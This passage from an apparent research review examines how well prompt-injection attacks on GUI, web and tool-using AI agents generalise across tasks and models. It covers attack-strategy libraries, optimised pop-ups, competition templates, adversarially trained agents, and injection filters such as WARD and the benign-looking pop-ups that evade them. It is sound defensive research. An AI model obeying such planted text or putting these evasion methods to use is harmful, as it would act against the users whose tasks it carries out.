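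| Backbone model | Starting text | Guessed request | EVA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4% | 58.9% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.1% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.6% | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4-Vision-Preview | 23.6% | 44.0% | 61.4% |

EVA has the highest average success rate for every model, but not the highest rate on every site. With GPT-4-Vision-Preview on the Gmail copy, EVA succeeded in 18.5% of cases, while guessed requests succeeded in 49.7% and the starting text in 26.4%.

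Although the attacker does not know the request, the test tasks may not have been held out. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they found the rules on different tasks from the 252 in the test. If they used the same tasks for both, some of the success may come from fitting the rules to those tasks. They also searched for the rules on the same four sites and with all five models in the table, so the results do not show whether the rules would work on new sites or models.

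### Does a poor fit protect unforeseen tasks?

These experiments leave open whether attacks will mostly fail on tasks the attacker did not foresee. Even if fitted text works better and text written for the wrong task works badly, the attacker might guess the task, or general text might work well enough to replace fitted text.

A made-up example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that text fitted to one request succeeds 80% of the time on that request and 10% on any other, and that general text succeeds 40% of the time on every request. On a food-delivery site where 60% of visitors want to order a meal, text about ordering would succeed in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of cases. On a desktop where the most common request accounts for only 5% of use, text fitted to that request would succeed in 13.5% of cases, so the attacker would do better with the general text, at 40%. Knowing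 each request would raise both rates to 80%, a large gain, but an attacker who knew only how people use the site or computer would still often succeed.

Many pages and apps are more like the food-delivery site than the desktop because they serve few purposes. A login page serves essentially one, and a calendar app serves a handful. Korgul and colleagues note that users often give agents nearly identical jobs, such as summarising emails, which lets attackers anticipate them. The attacker may not need to settle on one guess, since *AdInject* put several into a single advertisement. The decoys that Li and colleagues built into Android apps misled agents on most test tasks without relying on any guess about the individual request.

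A low success rate for guessed text does not mean that the requests were hard to guess. On EVA's copy of Amazon, pop-ups with guessed requests succeeded in 9.3% of cases against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 81.7% against Qwen3-VL-8B. The guesses were based on the screen, not on the agent under attack, so differences in the accuracy of the guesses are unlikely to explain the gap. The two models probably reacted differently to similar text.

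### Newer models

GPT-4-Vision-Preview, one of the models in EVA, was already too old for Zhang, Yu and Yang, who left it out of their 2024 selection because OpenAI was retiring it. The newest models in the other experiments on fit date from 2025. Models from 2026 resist fixed text much better, as the pop-up tests in *ANGLER* showed. *SIR* (2026) reports that a hand-written injection succeeded in 16% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Claude Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried to reproduce the techniques of four earlier studies, TRAP among them, on newer models and recorded no successes in 40 attempts. (With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.)

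Adapting the attack text to each scenario by hand adds little against some models. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested this on agents that call software tools. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard templates succeeded at most 0.9% of the time, and adapted text succeeded 3.0% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, the rates were at most 5.0% for standard templates and 5.6% for adapted text.

Attackers succeed far more often when they can keep revising an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then revised the injection for each task and agent until it worked, making up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% for the other five.

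Part of that rise comes from having more attempts. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of failing on each of 64 attempts, the attacker would succeed on 27% of tasks without improving the text. The remaining gain could come from a better fit with the task or the agent, or from wording that would work on any task. Testing each successful injection on the other 1,023 tasks would help separate these explanations.

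## Attack strategies learned on some tasks and tried on others

An attacker whose injection works on one task can plant the same text where agents will meet it on other tasks, or work out why it succeeded and write new text for each task along the same lines. The decoys in Android apps and the optimised images were tests of the first approach, since the content stayed the same while the instructions changed. EVA's rules are an example of the second, because a program used them to write new pop-ups for each site.

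### Carrying over a method instead of a text

Write $s(z,t)$ for the chance that content $z$ succeeds on task $t$. An attacker who reuses content settles on one $z$ using the design tasks. An attacker who reuses a strategy keeps a library $L$ of general advice instead, and gives it to a writer $W$, usually a language model, together with a description of the new task:

$$\text{reused content: } s(z,\,t) \qquad\qquad \text{reused strategy: } s\big(W(L,t),\,t\big)$$

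The second attacker's text is less likely to fit a new task poorly, because it is newly written and can refer to that task. Lucky wording also matters less, because the attacker doesn't reuse the wording. Selection can still mislead, because the attacker keeps the advice that worked on the design tasks, and some of it may have worked there by chance.

The advantage depends on the writer knowing $t$. Even if a task wasn't used to build the library, the writer can know it fully when writing the attack. This happens in the two tests of strategy libraries described below, where the writer receives the user's request for every test case. EVA's rules had to work without the request. A stranger who posts a comment doesn't normally see it either, and can at best guess it from the page.

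A capable writer may also succeed with no library at all, so a high success rate on new tasks does not show that the advice helped. The library's contribution is the difference it makes on the same tasks:

$$\text{gain} = s\big(W(L,t),\,t\big) - s\big(W(\varnothing,t),\,t\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty library, or for whatever advice the writer had before the learning began. A library that adds 20 points on both design tasks and held-out tasks has carried over completely, even if the two success rates differ. If it adds 20 points on the first and nothing on the second, it has not carried over, however high the second rate is.

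### The same text on fifty new tasks

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, measured what happens when the text does not change. Their agents shop, handle email or run operating-system commands by calling tools, so they are not clearly GUI agents. The attack aims to slow the agent down with a short planted text that sends it to the attacker's page, where it reasons at length before returning to the user's task. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent opens the page, multiplied by the share in which it then takes up the page's content.

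The researchers optimised a text on one task and tried it on 50 other tasks for the same agent. They did this with three source tasks and averaged the results. For comparison, they also optimised a separate text for each task.

| Agent | Model | Text optimised for each task | Text optimised on one other task | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | LLaMA-3.1-70B | 87% | 31% | 36% |
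| Email | LLaMA-3.1-70B | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Operating system | LLaMA-3.1-70B | 80% | 24% | 30% |
| Shopping | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48% | 19% | 40% |
| Email | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42% | 16% | 38% |
| Operating system | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32% | 13% | 41% |

The gap is 56 to 58 points with LLaMA and 19 to 29 points with GPT-3.5, but the attack lost about two thirds of its successes with both models. When it did work on a new task, its effect was still severe. The LLaMA shopping agent produced 7.6 times its usual amount of reasoning, compared with 9.7 times on tasks the text was designed for.

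Most of the drop in success rate came with the first change of task. A text optimised on the shopping agent succeeded 29% of the time on the email agent and 24% on the operating-system agent, about as often as texts optimised on other tasks for those same agents. This resembles the pattern in Mind2Web and AndroidControl, where agents did worse on unfamiliar material but only slightly worse again as it became less familiar. The pattern may not hold for other attacks. The success rate of UDora, an earlier method in the same comparison, fell from 84% to 21% on new shopping tasks and then to 11% and 9% on the other two agents.

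It is also hardest to generalise from a single source task. Aichberger and colleagues' images worked on new screens only when they were designed on many pairs of prompt and screen. Text optimised over many tasks might likewise keep more than a third of its success, but the OTora experiments did not test this. An attacker who knows the task would save little money by reusing text from another task anyway, because optimising the short text for one shopping task cost about $10 in calls to GPT-3.5.

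### Templates with blanks

A template is something between a fixed text and a general method. Its wording stays the same except for blanks that the attacker fills in for each case. In *AgentVigil*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for such templates. It starts from a collection of existing ones, uses a language model to vary them, and prioritises those that succeed often or succeed where earlier ones failed. The blanks can hold the user's task, the attacker's goal and the name of the model.

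The researchers ran the search on two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests assistants that call tools for email, calendars and similar services. VWA-Adv tests web agents on tasks from VisualWebArena, and the attacker used only text in this benchmark. They randomly split AgentDojo into 142 design cases and 173 test cases, and VWA-Adv into 99 design cases and 100 test cases. They took the five best templates from each search and counted a case as a success if any of the five worked. For comparison, they tested the benchmarks' own hand-written prompts.

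| Benchmark and model | Attack | Design cases | Test cases | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | AgentVigil | 71% | 65% | 6 points |
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | Hand-written | 38% | 34% | 4 points |
| VWA-Adv, GPT-4o | AgentVigil | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| VWA-Adv, GPT-4o | Hand-written | 36% | 44% | −8 points |

Taken alone, AgentVigil's rates suggest a gap of 6 points on AgentDojo and almost none on VWA-Adv. The hand-written prompts change this reading. The benchmarks' authors wrote them before anyone divided the cases, so any change in their success rate reflects a difference in difficulty, or chance. Subtracting that change gives an adjusted gap:

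$$(71-65)-(38-34)=2 \qquad\qquad (60-59)-(36-44)=9$$

The test cases for web tasks seem to have been easier, so there may be a loss of about 9 points despite the nearly perfect result. If the errors in the four rates are independent, the adjusted figures have standard errors of about 8 points for AgentDojo and 10 for VWA-Adv, so both are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 15 points. The adjustment also assumes that an easier set raises the rates of both attacks by the same number of points.

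The study's headline figure for GPT-4o on the web design cases is 70%, which apparently covers everything the search found. The 60% figure covers only the five selected templates. Comparing the 59% on test cases with 70% instead of 60% would widen the gap from 1 point to 11, mostly because the two figures would cover different sets of templates.

There are two reasons to expect a small gap here. First, the search added fairly little to the starting collection, whose templates came from people and earlier research and already succeeded in 63% of the design cases on AgentDojo and 54% on VWA-Adv. Second, each AgentDojo case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the researchers describe dividing these pairs at random. If each request appears with six different goals and 45% of pairs go into the design set, the chance that a given request is entirely absent from the design set is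 about $0.55^6$, or 3%. Most "unseen" cases in such a split would combine a request and a goal that had each already appeared in the design set.

Scoring five templates together also makes the attack look more effective. If each template succeeded independently and equally often, a 19% success rate for each would produce a joint rate of 65%. An attacker who can plant only one text should expect a success rate between 19% and 65%.

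The templates transferred less well to another model than to other tasks. Those found against o3-mini succeeded in 19% of AgentDojo's test cases when used on GPT-4o, while the hand-written prompts succeeded in 25%.

### A frozen library and one new workflow

In *SIR*, Xiong and colleagues transferred advice on how to attack between tasks, rather than the wording of the attacks. Their cases come from *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark that combines isolated copies of websites with a working desktop system. The user asks an agent to follow set-up instructions in a forum thread, and the attacker controls one comment in that thread. A program checks the final state of the machine, and a run counts as a success only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task.

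The attacking model starts with 11 pieces of general advice from the researchers and writes a new comment for each case. When an attempt fails, the model reads the log in a second call and proposes more advice. The five best proposals stay in a library used for all cases, and the model's weights do not change.

The researchers ran this process on 50 design cases, allowing up to ten attempts at each. Then they froze the library, switched off the learning, and made one attempt at each of 50 held-out cases. On both sets, they compared the attacker with and without the learned advice.

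| Backbone model | Design cases, starting advice | Design cases, with learning | Held-out cases, starting advice | Held-out cases, frozen library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% | 6% | 26% |

The gain from the learned advice is 20 points on both the design cases and the held-out cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Claude Opus 4.8, it is 14 points on the design cases and 8 on the held-out cases. The advice seems to help beyond the cases that produced it.

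The 54% is the share of cases in which at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded, while the 48% comes from one attempt per case, so the 6-point difference should not be reported as a generalisation gap. How much the extra attempts matter depends on how similar the attempts are. For example, a 34% success rate over ten attempts would mean a 4% rate for a single attempt if the attempts were independent, but a 34% rate if every case either always or never succeeded.

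The held-out cases may also have been easier to attack. With only the starting advice, one attempt per held-out case succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 12% of cases, while up to ten attempts per design case succeeded in 10%. The difference is only one case, but ten attempts should have produced a clearly higher rate than one. Easier user tasks would explain little, because agents finished the user's task in at least 94% of the design cases even under attack. A different mix of attacker goals could explain more. Against Claude Opus 4.6, success in the design cases ranged from 20% when the goal was to send data out to 100% when it was to stop a service, but the study gives no such breakdown for the held-out cases.

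The paper also reports the average number of attempts per success, which allows a rough comparison on equal terms. The 27 design cases that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 took 1.2 attempts on average, or 32 or 33 in total. At least one of those cases and at most six needed more than one attempt, so between 42% and 52% of the 50 design cases succeeded on the first try. The held-out rate of 48% falls inside that range. By the same reasoning, first-try success on the design cases was at most 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22% for Gemini, below the held-out rates of 20% and 26%. These figures show no sign of a gap, but the comparison favours the held-out cases because the library was still growing during the first attempts at the design cases.

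The samples are small, and Xiong and colleagues applied a paired significance test to their main results but not to these. On Gemini, the frozen library raised the number of successes from 3 to 13, which would be significant at the 5% level under the same test however the individual cases pair up. On Claude Opus 4.8, it raised them from 6 to 10, which would not be significant under any pairing. On Claude Opus 4.6, it raised them from 14 to 24, and whether that is significant depends on how many cases succeeded only without the library.

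Even these calculations treat the 50 held-out cases as separate pieces of evidence, but all 50 use the same user request, to install a particular software package, and differ in what the attacker wants. The design cases use two other requests, to set up a browser extension and to create a shortcut for a terminal command. The experiment therefore tests only one unseen user request. The attacker's goals may not be new, because the researchers guarantee only that each combination of request and goal is new.

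The new request also resembles the old ones. All three involve reading technical instructions in a forum and carrying them out in a terminal, with the attacker's comment in the same place. On the ladder of novelty, this is a new goal in the same application. Advice learned there might fail in a calendar or a shop, where an agent has less reason to run commands that a stranger recommends. Xiong and colleagues state that their test does not establish transfer to other kinds of application or ways of delivering the attack.

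Some of the gain may come from things other than the general method. Each learned entry includes an example written for a design case, so the writer could borrow wording as well as ideas. The writer with the library also has more guidance. Comparing it with a writer given the same amount of advice from another source, such as more suggestions from the researchers, would show how much of the gain depends on learning from failures.

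### A library that keeps learning during the test

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Genesis*, used a much larger set of tasks. They split 840 Mind2Web tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking into 240 for training and 600 for testing. The attacker hides text in a page's code to change a detail of the agent's action, such as which product it orders. An attack succeeds if the agent's action exactly matches the one the attacker intended within ten attempts.

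For each task, the attacking model retrieves the ten most relevant strategies from its library, combines or alters them, and writes new text. Another model then summarises what happened and adds an entry to the library. The researchers compared an attacker that had first learned on the 240 training tasks with one that began the test with an empty library and one that had no library. The table gives success on the test tasks against SeeAct, an agent that reads both the screenshot and the page's code.

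| Backbone model | No library | Library empty at the start | Library learned on 240 tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | 19.3% | 24.0% |

Prior learning helped by 5 to 9 points here and by 4 to 9 points against a second agent, WebExperT. But in both versions with a library, the attacker kept learning throughout the test. The last two columns therefore measure the value of a head start, which is smaller than the value of the strategies themselves.

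A simple model makes the difference visible. Let $f(n)$ be the success rate after the attacker has learned from $n$ tasks, and suppose that training and test tasks are alike. The prepared attacker works through the test with experience of 240 to 840 tasks, and the unprepared one with 0 to 600. The stretch from 240 to 600 is common to both and cancels out:

$$\bar f_{240\text{ to }840} - \bar f_{0\text{ to }600} = \frac{240}{600}\left(\bar f_{600\text{ to }840} - \bar f_{0\text{ to }240}\right)$$

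With GPT-4o, the left side is 8.5 points, so the bracket must be about 21 points. Under this model, an attacker with experience of 600 to 840 tasks has a success rate about 21 points higher than a beginner on its first 240. A graph of success rate against position in the test would show whether this is right. If the success rate instead levelled off after about 100 tasks, something else would have to explain the advantage of prior learning, such as unusually instructive training tasks.

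The test tasks are also not strictly held out, because the attacker keeps learning during testing. It may try each task up to ten times, and it uses what it learns on later tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly an attacker adapts to new tasks than of whether a finished library works on them. The study reports no success rate on the 240 training tasks, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated.

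The split is by task and not by domain, since all four areas of the web appear on both sides. With GPT-4o and SeeAct, prior learning added 10 to 12 points in finance, medicine and cooking but only 0.2 points in housing, a difference the average conceals. Prior learning did raise the housing figure from 38.4% to 47.0% when the agent was WebExperT, so learned strategies can help on housing sites. The gap with SeeAct could be due to chance, as there are perhaps 150 tasks per area, though a gap that large would be unusual.

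### What people reuse

The libraries in these experiments came from language models that had practised on one benchmark, but people develop attack strategies too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved agents operating a graphical interface, and the others involved agents that write code or call tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no trace of it in its final answer to the user. In total, 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

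To look for reuse, the researchers grouped successful attacks with very similar text and kept the groups that spanned at least three scenarios. The 63 attacks in the largest group differ only slightly, and they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A single template can evidently work across quite different tasks with a few words changed each time.

The groups contain only successes, so we can't calculate from them how often the template works. The 63 might come from a hundred attempts or from several thousand. Participants could also choose where to try a template and drop it where it failed, so the 20 scenarios without a success may include some where nobody tried it.

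Broad templates were also rare. The researchers found five groups of lightly edited copies that worked across three or more scenarios. These groups contained 117 attacks, under 5% of the 2,679 successful attacks the researchers selected for further testing and a smaller share of all successes. Four participants each wrote all the attacks in one of the four widest groups, so the reuse partly reflects the habits of a few people.

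Dziemian and colleagues looked for shared strategies as well as shared text. They used language models to sort the attempts into 27 broad approaches, then ranked these by success for each kind of agent. Only one approach was among the top three for more than one kind. This suggests that a strategy learned on coding agents may be a poor guide to attacking agents that operate screens, and it is a reason to be cautious about extending the *SIR* result beyond its forum. But the rankings are rough, because each attempt received about four labels and an approach favoured by skilled participants would look effective even if it contributed little. The attacker's goal also differed between kinds of agent.

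The participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to induce. Like the writers in *SIR* and *Genesis*, they adapted a method to a task they knew. Their success does not show that the same text would work on a request they could not see.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 attacks selected from the competition, many failed even on the original scenario and model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded a second time. This affects how to read all of these tests, because an attack that has succeeded once may have a true success rate well below 100% on the task it was written for. Suppose such attacks succeed 60% of the time when repeated on their own task and 45% of the time on a new one. Treating the original success as a 100% rate would suggest a drop of 55 points, but only 15 of those would come from the change of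 task. The researchers repeated the attacks across models but kept each in its own scenario, so the success rate of these attacks on new tasks is still unknown.

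## Agents and filters trained on some cases and attacked on others

Developers, like attackers, can practise on some tasks before facing others. They can train an agent on example screens and correct actions, or train a separate filter to spot adversarial content before the agent acts on it. In the studies below, "known" means known to the agent or the filter, not to the attacker.

### A GUI-trained agent on live tasks

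AgentHazard, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has a live part and a static part. In the live part, agents carry out 122 tasks in 12 Android apps while a program alters text that an outsider could have written. In the static part, which has over 3,000 attack scenarios, a model sees a single screen from one of 33 commercial apps and chooses one action. The average misleading rate was 42.0% in the live part and 36.1% in the static part.

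On the live tasks, UI-TARS-1.5, a commercial agent that its developer fine-tuned for GUI work, took a misleading action in 8.8% of runs, compared with 31.8% to 59.0% for the other 12 combinations of agent and model. It also completed the most tasks, 55.3% without an attack and 52.4% with one, so it is unlikely to have avoided misleading actions just by failing before it reached the planted text.

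Liu and colleagues conclude that GUI-specific training makes agents more robust. They suggest that a model trained this way learns to choose an element by its properties, and so depends less on the element's particular text. The comparison can't establish that the training is responsible, because UI-TARS-1.5 also differs from the other agents in its model and software. Two of the other agents, UGround and Aria-UI, contain a GUI-trained model too, but it only locates an element on the screen after GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini has decided what to do. These two agents had misleading rates of 46.7% to 59.0%. If GUI training protects an agent, it may do so only when the trained model makes the decisions.

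GUI-trained agents had less of an advantage in other tests. The pop-ups that Lu and colleagues generated from learned rules succeeded about as often against UI-TARS-1.5-7B as against GPT-4-Vision-Preview. In the Android benchmark by Chen and colleagues, attacks succeeded least often against the two GUI-specialised agents among the six tested. Those two also failed most often to reach the planted content, so Chen and colleagues caution that the lower rates may partly reflect poor execution.

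### Separating skill from resistance

AgentHazard's results for the M3A agent show that a larger fall in task success can accompany a lower misleading rate. With GPT-4o, M3A's task success fell by 28.5 percentage points, and it took misleading actions in 50.5% of runs. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, its task success fell by only 17.0 points, but it took misleading actions in 59.0% of runs.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose that adversarial content harms a run only by causing a misleading action. Then

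$$\text{fall in task success} = b \times m \times d$$

where $b$ is the agent's success rate without an attack, $m$ is the share of those successful runs in which the content would mislead it, and $d$ is the share of those misled runs that then fail. Take two agents with $m$ at 50% and $d$ at 80%. If one normally completes 50% of its tasks and the other 10%, the first loses 20 points and the second loses 4, although the same content misleads them equally often.

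The formula also gives a rough check on the published figures. If content misled agents as often on tasks they could do as on tasks they couldn't, the fall in success rate could not exceed the clean success rate times the misleading rate. For M3A with GPT-4o, that limit is 47.4% × 50.5%, or 23.9 points, but the fall was 28.5 points. The fall exceeds the limit in 8 of the 13 combinations. One possible reason is that agents reach the planted text more often on tasks they are good at. The text may also have disrupted some runs without causing either of the two actions that counted as misleading.

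Another possible reason is that the clean and attacked rates cover different mixtures of tasks. All 13 clean success rates are consistent with 76 tasks run twice, while most of the attacked rates are consistent with 122 tasks run twice. Some tasks may therefore appear with more than one attack and count more heavily in the attacked average.

The misleading rate is a better measure of resistance, but it also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that never reaches the planted text counts as not misled. A weak agent may end the task early on that screen for reasons unrelated to the text, and it would still count as misled because ending early is one of the two misleading actions. Liu and colleagues do not report how often each agent took the two misleading actions on unaltered screens.

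The same confound would affect a comparison between tasks an agent has practised and tasks it hasn't. Without an attack, the agent will usually succeed more often on the practised tasks, so the attack will seem to do more damage there even if it misleads the agent no more often.

### One model trained in two ways

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids comparing different agents. They fine-tuned two versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. They trained one on clean screens and the other on screens containing adversarial text, with the correct actions in both cases. Each version was trained for a single pass through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

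| Training | Task success, clean | Task success, attacked | Successes lost | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 6.1% | 45% | 61.5% |
| Clean screens | 44.6% | 7.5% | 83% | 74.6% |
| Attacked screens | 43.0% | 24.5% | 43% | 30.6% |

Training on clean screens quadrupled the model's success rate without attacks, but almost none of that improvement remained when the screens were attacked. The model also took misleading actions more often than before training. Training on attacked screens produced nearly the same success rate without attacks and halved the original rate of misleading actions, but the model was still misled in almost a third of cases.

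Adversarial text misled the untrained model twice as often as it misled the version trained on attacks. But the untrained model's task success fell by only 4.9 points, compared with 18.5 for the version trained on attacks and 37.1 for the version trained on clean screens. Ranking the three by the fall in task success would therefore wrongly make the untrained model the most robust.

Liu and colleagues wanted training examples that included reasoning, so they collected static cases that GPT and Claude models had answered correctly. The test set therefore consists mainly of cases that those models got wrong. These figures are based on a split by difficulty, unlike the splits by website or domain in Mind2Web.

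A test set made of a stronger model's failures is harder than a random sample of new cases. It probably contains a high share of attacks that fooled GPT or Claude, so the misleading rates in the table may be higher than on ordinary new screens. It may also contain more cases with ambiguous requests or faulty scoring rules, which would lower any model's success rate. The 30.6% is encouraging in one respect, because the model trained on attacks that strong models resisted and still improved on attacks that those models mostly failed to resist.

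However, the split does not ensure that the test screens were new. If a model answered a clean screen correctly but failed on the attacked version, the clean version could go into the training data and the attacked version into the test set, with the same request and the same correct button. Liu and colleagues describe no separation by screen or app that would rule this out. They also do not report the misleading rates for the training cases, so readers cannot tell how much of the protection carried over to the test.

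### Why GUI training helped in one case and hurt in the other

UI-TARS-1.5 had GUI training and was hard to mislead, while Qwen became easier to mislead after training on GUI tasks. The Qwen result is better evidence about the effect of training because it comes from the same test on the same model before and after. UI-TARS-1.5 has no such comparison, so some other feature of the agent may explain why it was hard to mislead.

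The tests also differed greatly. UI-TARS-1.5 worked through live tasks in simple open-source apps, while Qwen responded to single screens that stronger models had mostly failed on. Either agent might have performed differently on the other's test.

Even so, both results could be genuine effects of training. On a clean screen, text that matches the user's request nearly always marks the right place to click, and a model trained only on such screens may learn to rely on this. Liu and colleagues told a language model to make the text of the static attacks relevant to the task, which would exploit that reliance. Longer or more varied training might teach a model which control normally does a job, so that a matching phrase in the wrong place influences it less. If so, vulnerability would first rise and then fall during training. Attacking one model at successive points in its training would show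 whether this happens.

Liu and colleagues also present attention maps for one example screen. The version trained on clean cases concentrated on fewer regions than the untrained model, and the planted text was among them. The version trained on attacks did not focus on that text. This fits the idea of a learned habit, but one screen is weak evidence, and an attention map does not show why a model clicked.

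Neither result isolates the effect of familiarity with particular apps. It is not publicly known whether UI-TARS-1.5 trained on the 12 apps in the live test, and the fine-tuning results are not broken down by app. Even a breakdown by app could mislead, because some apps are easier to attack regardless of the agent's training. In the mobile study *MIRAGE*, attack success varied more between apps than between models. It was at least 30% on Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, and lower on apps such as WhatsApp and Spotify, where user-written content takes up less of the screen. An agent trained mostly on shopping and social media apps could therefore seem most vulnerable in the apps it knows best, only because those apps show more user-written content.

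### A filter tested on unseen sites

*BrowseSafe++* found that some models flagged an injection when asked to classify a page, then obeyed the same injection while carrying out a task on that page. This is one reason to put a separate filter, which has no task to carry out, in front of the agent.

A filter's detection rate on one kind of adversarial content can be a poor predictor of its rate on another. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to look for suspicious content in screenshots, it flagged 98.3% of screens with a pop-up window but only 37.9% of those with altered text in the app's own elements. It also flagged 10.3% of unaltered screens.

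Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a filter, *WARD*, on a much wider range of examples. It runs alongside the agent, reads the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, and predicts whether the page contains an attack. It has two small versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The main training set has about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Some overlay an element such as a banner or pop-up on a real web page, and others place text in the posts, emails or messages of a simulated platform.

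The researchers divided the pages by site before creating any attacks. The main training set used 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, a later round of training used 49 addresses and 4 platforms, and the test set used 50 addresses and 6 platforms. On the test set, the smaller version caught 99.60% of attacks and classified 99.33% of all pages correctly. Both versions also caught every attack in four outside benchmarks, including WASP and the pop-ups of Zhang, Yu and Yang.

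Three of those four benchmarks contain only attacked pages, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 100% on them. Other tests make it unlikely that this filter flags everything. On the pop-up benchmark, which has equal numbers of harmless and attacked pages, the smaller version classified 99.98% correctly. On ordinary web tasks, it raised false alarms in at most 0.35% of steps.

Cao and colleagues also trained versions of WARD on only one of the two kinds of example, which is their most direct test of an unfamiliar kind of attack. The table gives the share of attacks that the 0.8-billion-parameter version caught before the later rounds of training.

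| Training examples | Unseen sites (WARD's test set) | Pop-ups | VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and messages only | 95.33% | 81.17% | 99.35% |
| Overlaid elements only | 86.40% | 100.0% | 76.47% |
| Both | 98.80% | 99.74% | 98.69% |

A filter trained only on posts and messages missed almost a fifth of the pop-ups. A filter trained only on overlaid elements missed almost a quarter of the attacks in VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark that includes emails and chat messages. Adding the missing kind of example to the training data nearly closed both gaps. The full filter's near-perfect scores therefore show that it works on new sites and new designs for the kinds of attack it was trained on, but they are weaker evidence about kinds absent from its training data.

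Here too, VPI-Bench was "unseen" only in the sense that its pages were not in WARD's training data. Cao was also the lead author of VPI-Bench, so the people who planned that data knew what the benchmark's attacks looked like.

### A filter tested against an attacker that adapts

WARD's final round of training used an attacking model that rewrote its text whenever the filter caught it. Cao and colleagues then tested the filter with the same attacking model on sites it had not used before, allowing up to ten attempts per case instead of five. The attacker succeeded in 5.62% of cases against the smaller version of the filter and 3.12% against the larger one, which is consistent with 9 and 5 successes out of 160. Before the final round, the rates were 28.75% and 21.88%.

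Cao and colleagues argue that this test is still outside the training distribution because the sites are new and the attacker writes new text for each page. The sites are held out, but the attacking model, Gemini-3-Flash, also wrote the text for the main training set, so the filter may have learned patterns specific to that model's text.

A second test used another attacker, GPT-5.1, and another search method. The attacks succeeded against WARD in about 3% of 1,700 cases, compared with 46% to 92% against three other defences. However, these cases involved plain text for tasks such as answering questions and summarising reports. The study gives no false-alarm rate for them, so WARD may have stopped some attacks by flagging any text that didn't look like a normal web page.

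Cao and colleagues also describe an attack that got past the filter. The user wanted a list of cheap second-hand bicycles, and the planted box contained a made-up list in the requested format, with no instruction that the filter could recognise as hostile. They note that a filter strict enough to catch it would probably also flag many helpful boxes on ordinary sites.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

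Six months later, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested WARD on this harder kind of pop-up. The pop-ups look like routine notices about signing in, passing a security check or granting a permission, and only the button's destination is malicious. In earlier benchmarks, the page often states the harmful task openly. The researchers combined six pop-ups with three kinds of harm on copies of ten websites. This gave 180 pages each for computer agents, which see only a screenshot, and browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's interactive elements.

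An attack counted as complete if, before the filter raised an alarm, the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the permission. All the agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. For comparison, the researchers tested the openly worded pop-ups from VPI-Bench.

| Pages | Type of agent | No defence | WARD, 0.8B | WARD, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser | 35.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
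| VPI-Bench pop-ups | Computer | 82.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New pop-ups, fixed | Browser | 89.3% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| New pop-ups, fixed | Computer | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| New pop-ups, optimised | Browser | Not reported | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| New pop-ups, optimised | Computer | Not reported | 96.3% | 96.1% |

The VPI-Bench rows independently confirm Cao and colleagues' result. In the next two rows, the filter gives almost no protection once the kind of pop-up changes, even though the attacker had not yet adapted anything to the filter.

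For the last two rows, a language model revised each page for up to ten rounds, using the filter's explanations as feedback. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times, so lucky runs during the search do not inflate these rates. The optimisation raised the rates by 4 to 7 points. With a simpler detector that had raised no alarms on the fixed pages, the rate for browser agents rose by a similar amount, from 89.3% to 95.6%. Much of the gain against WARD may therefore come from pop-ups that persuade the agent better, since there was little detection left to evade.

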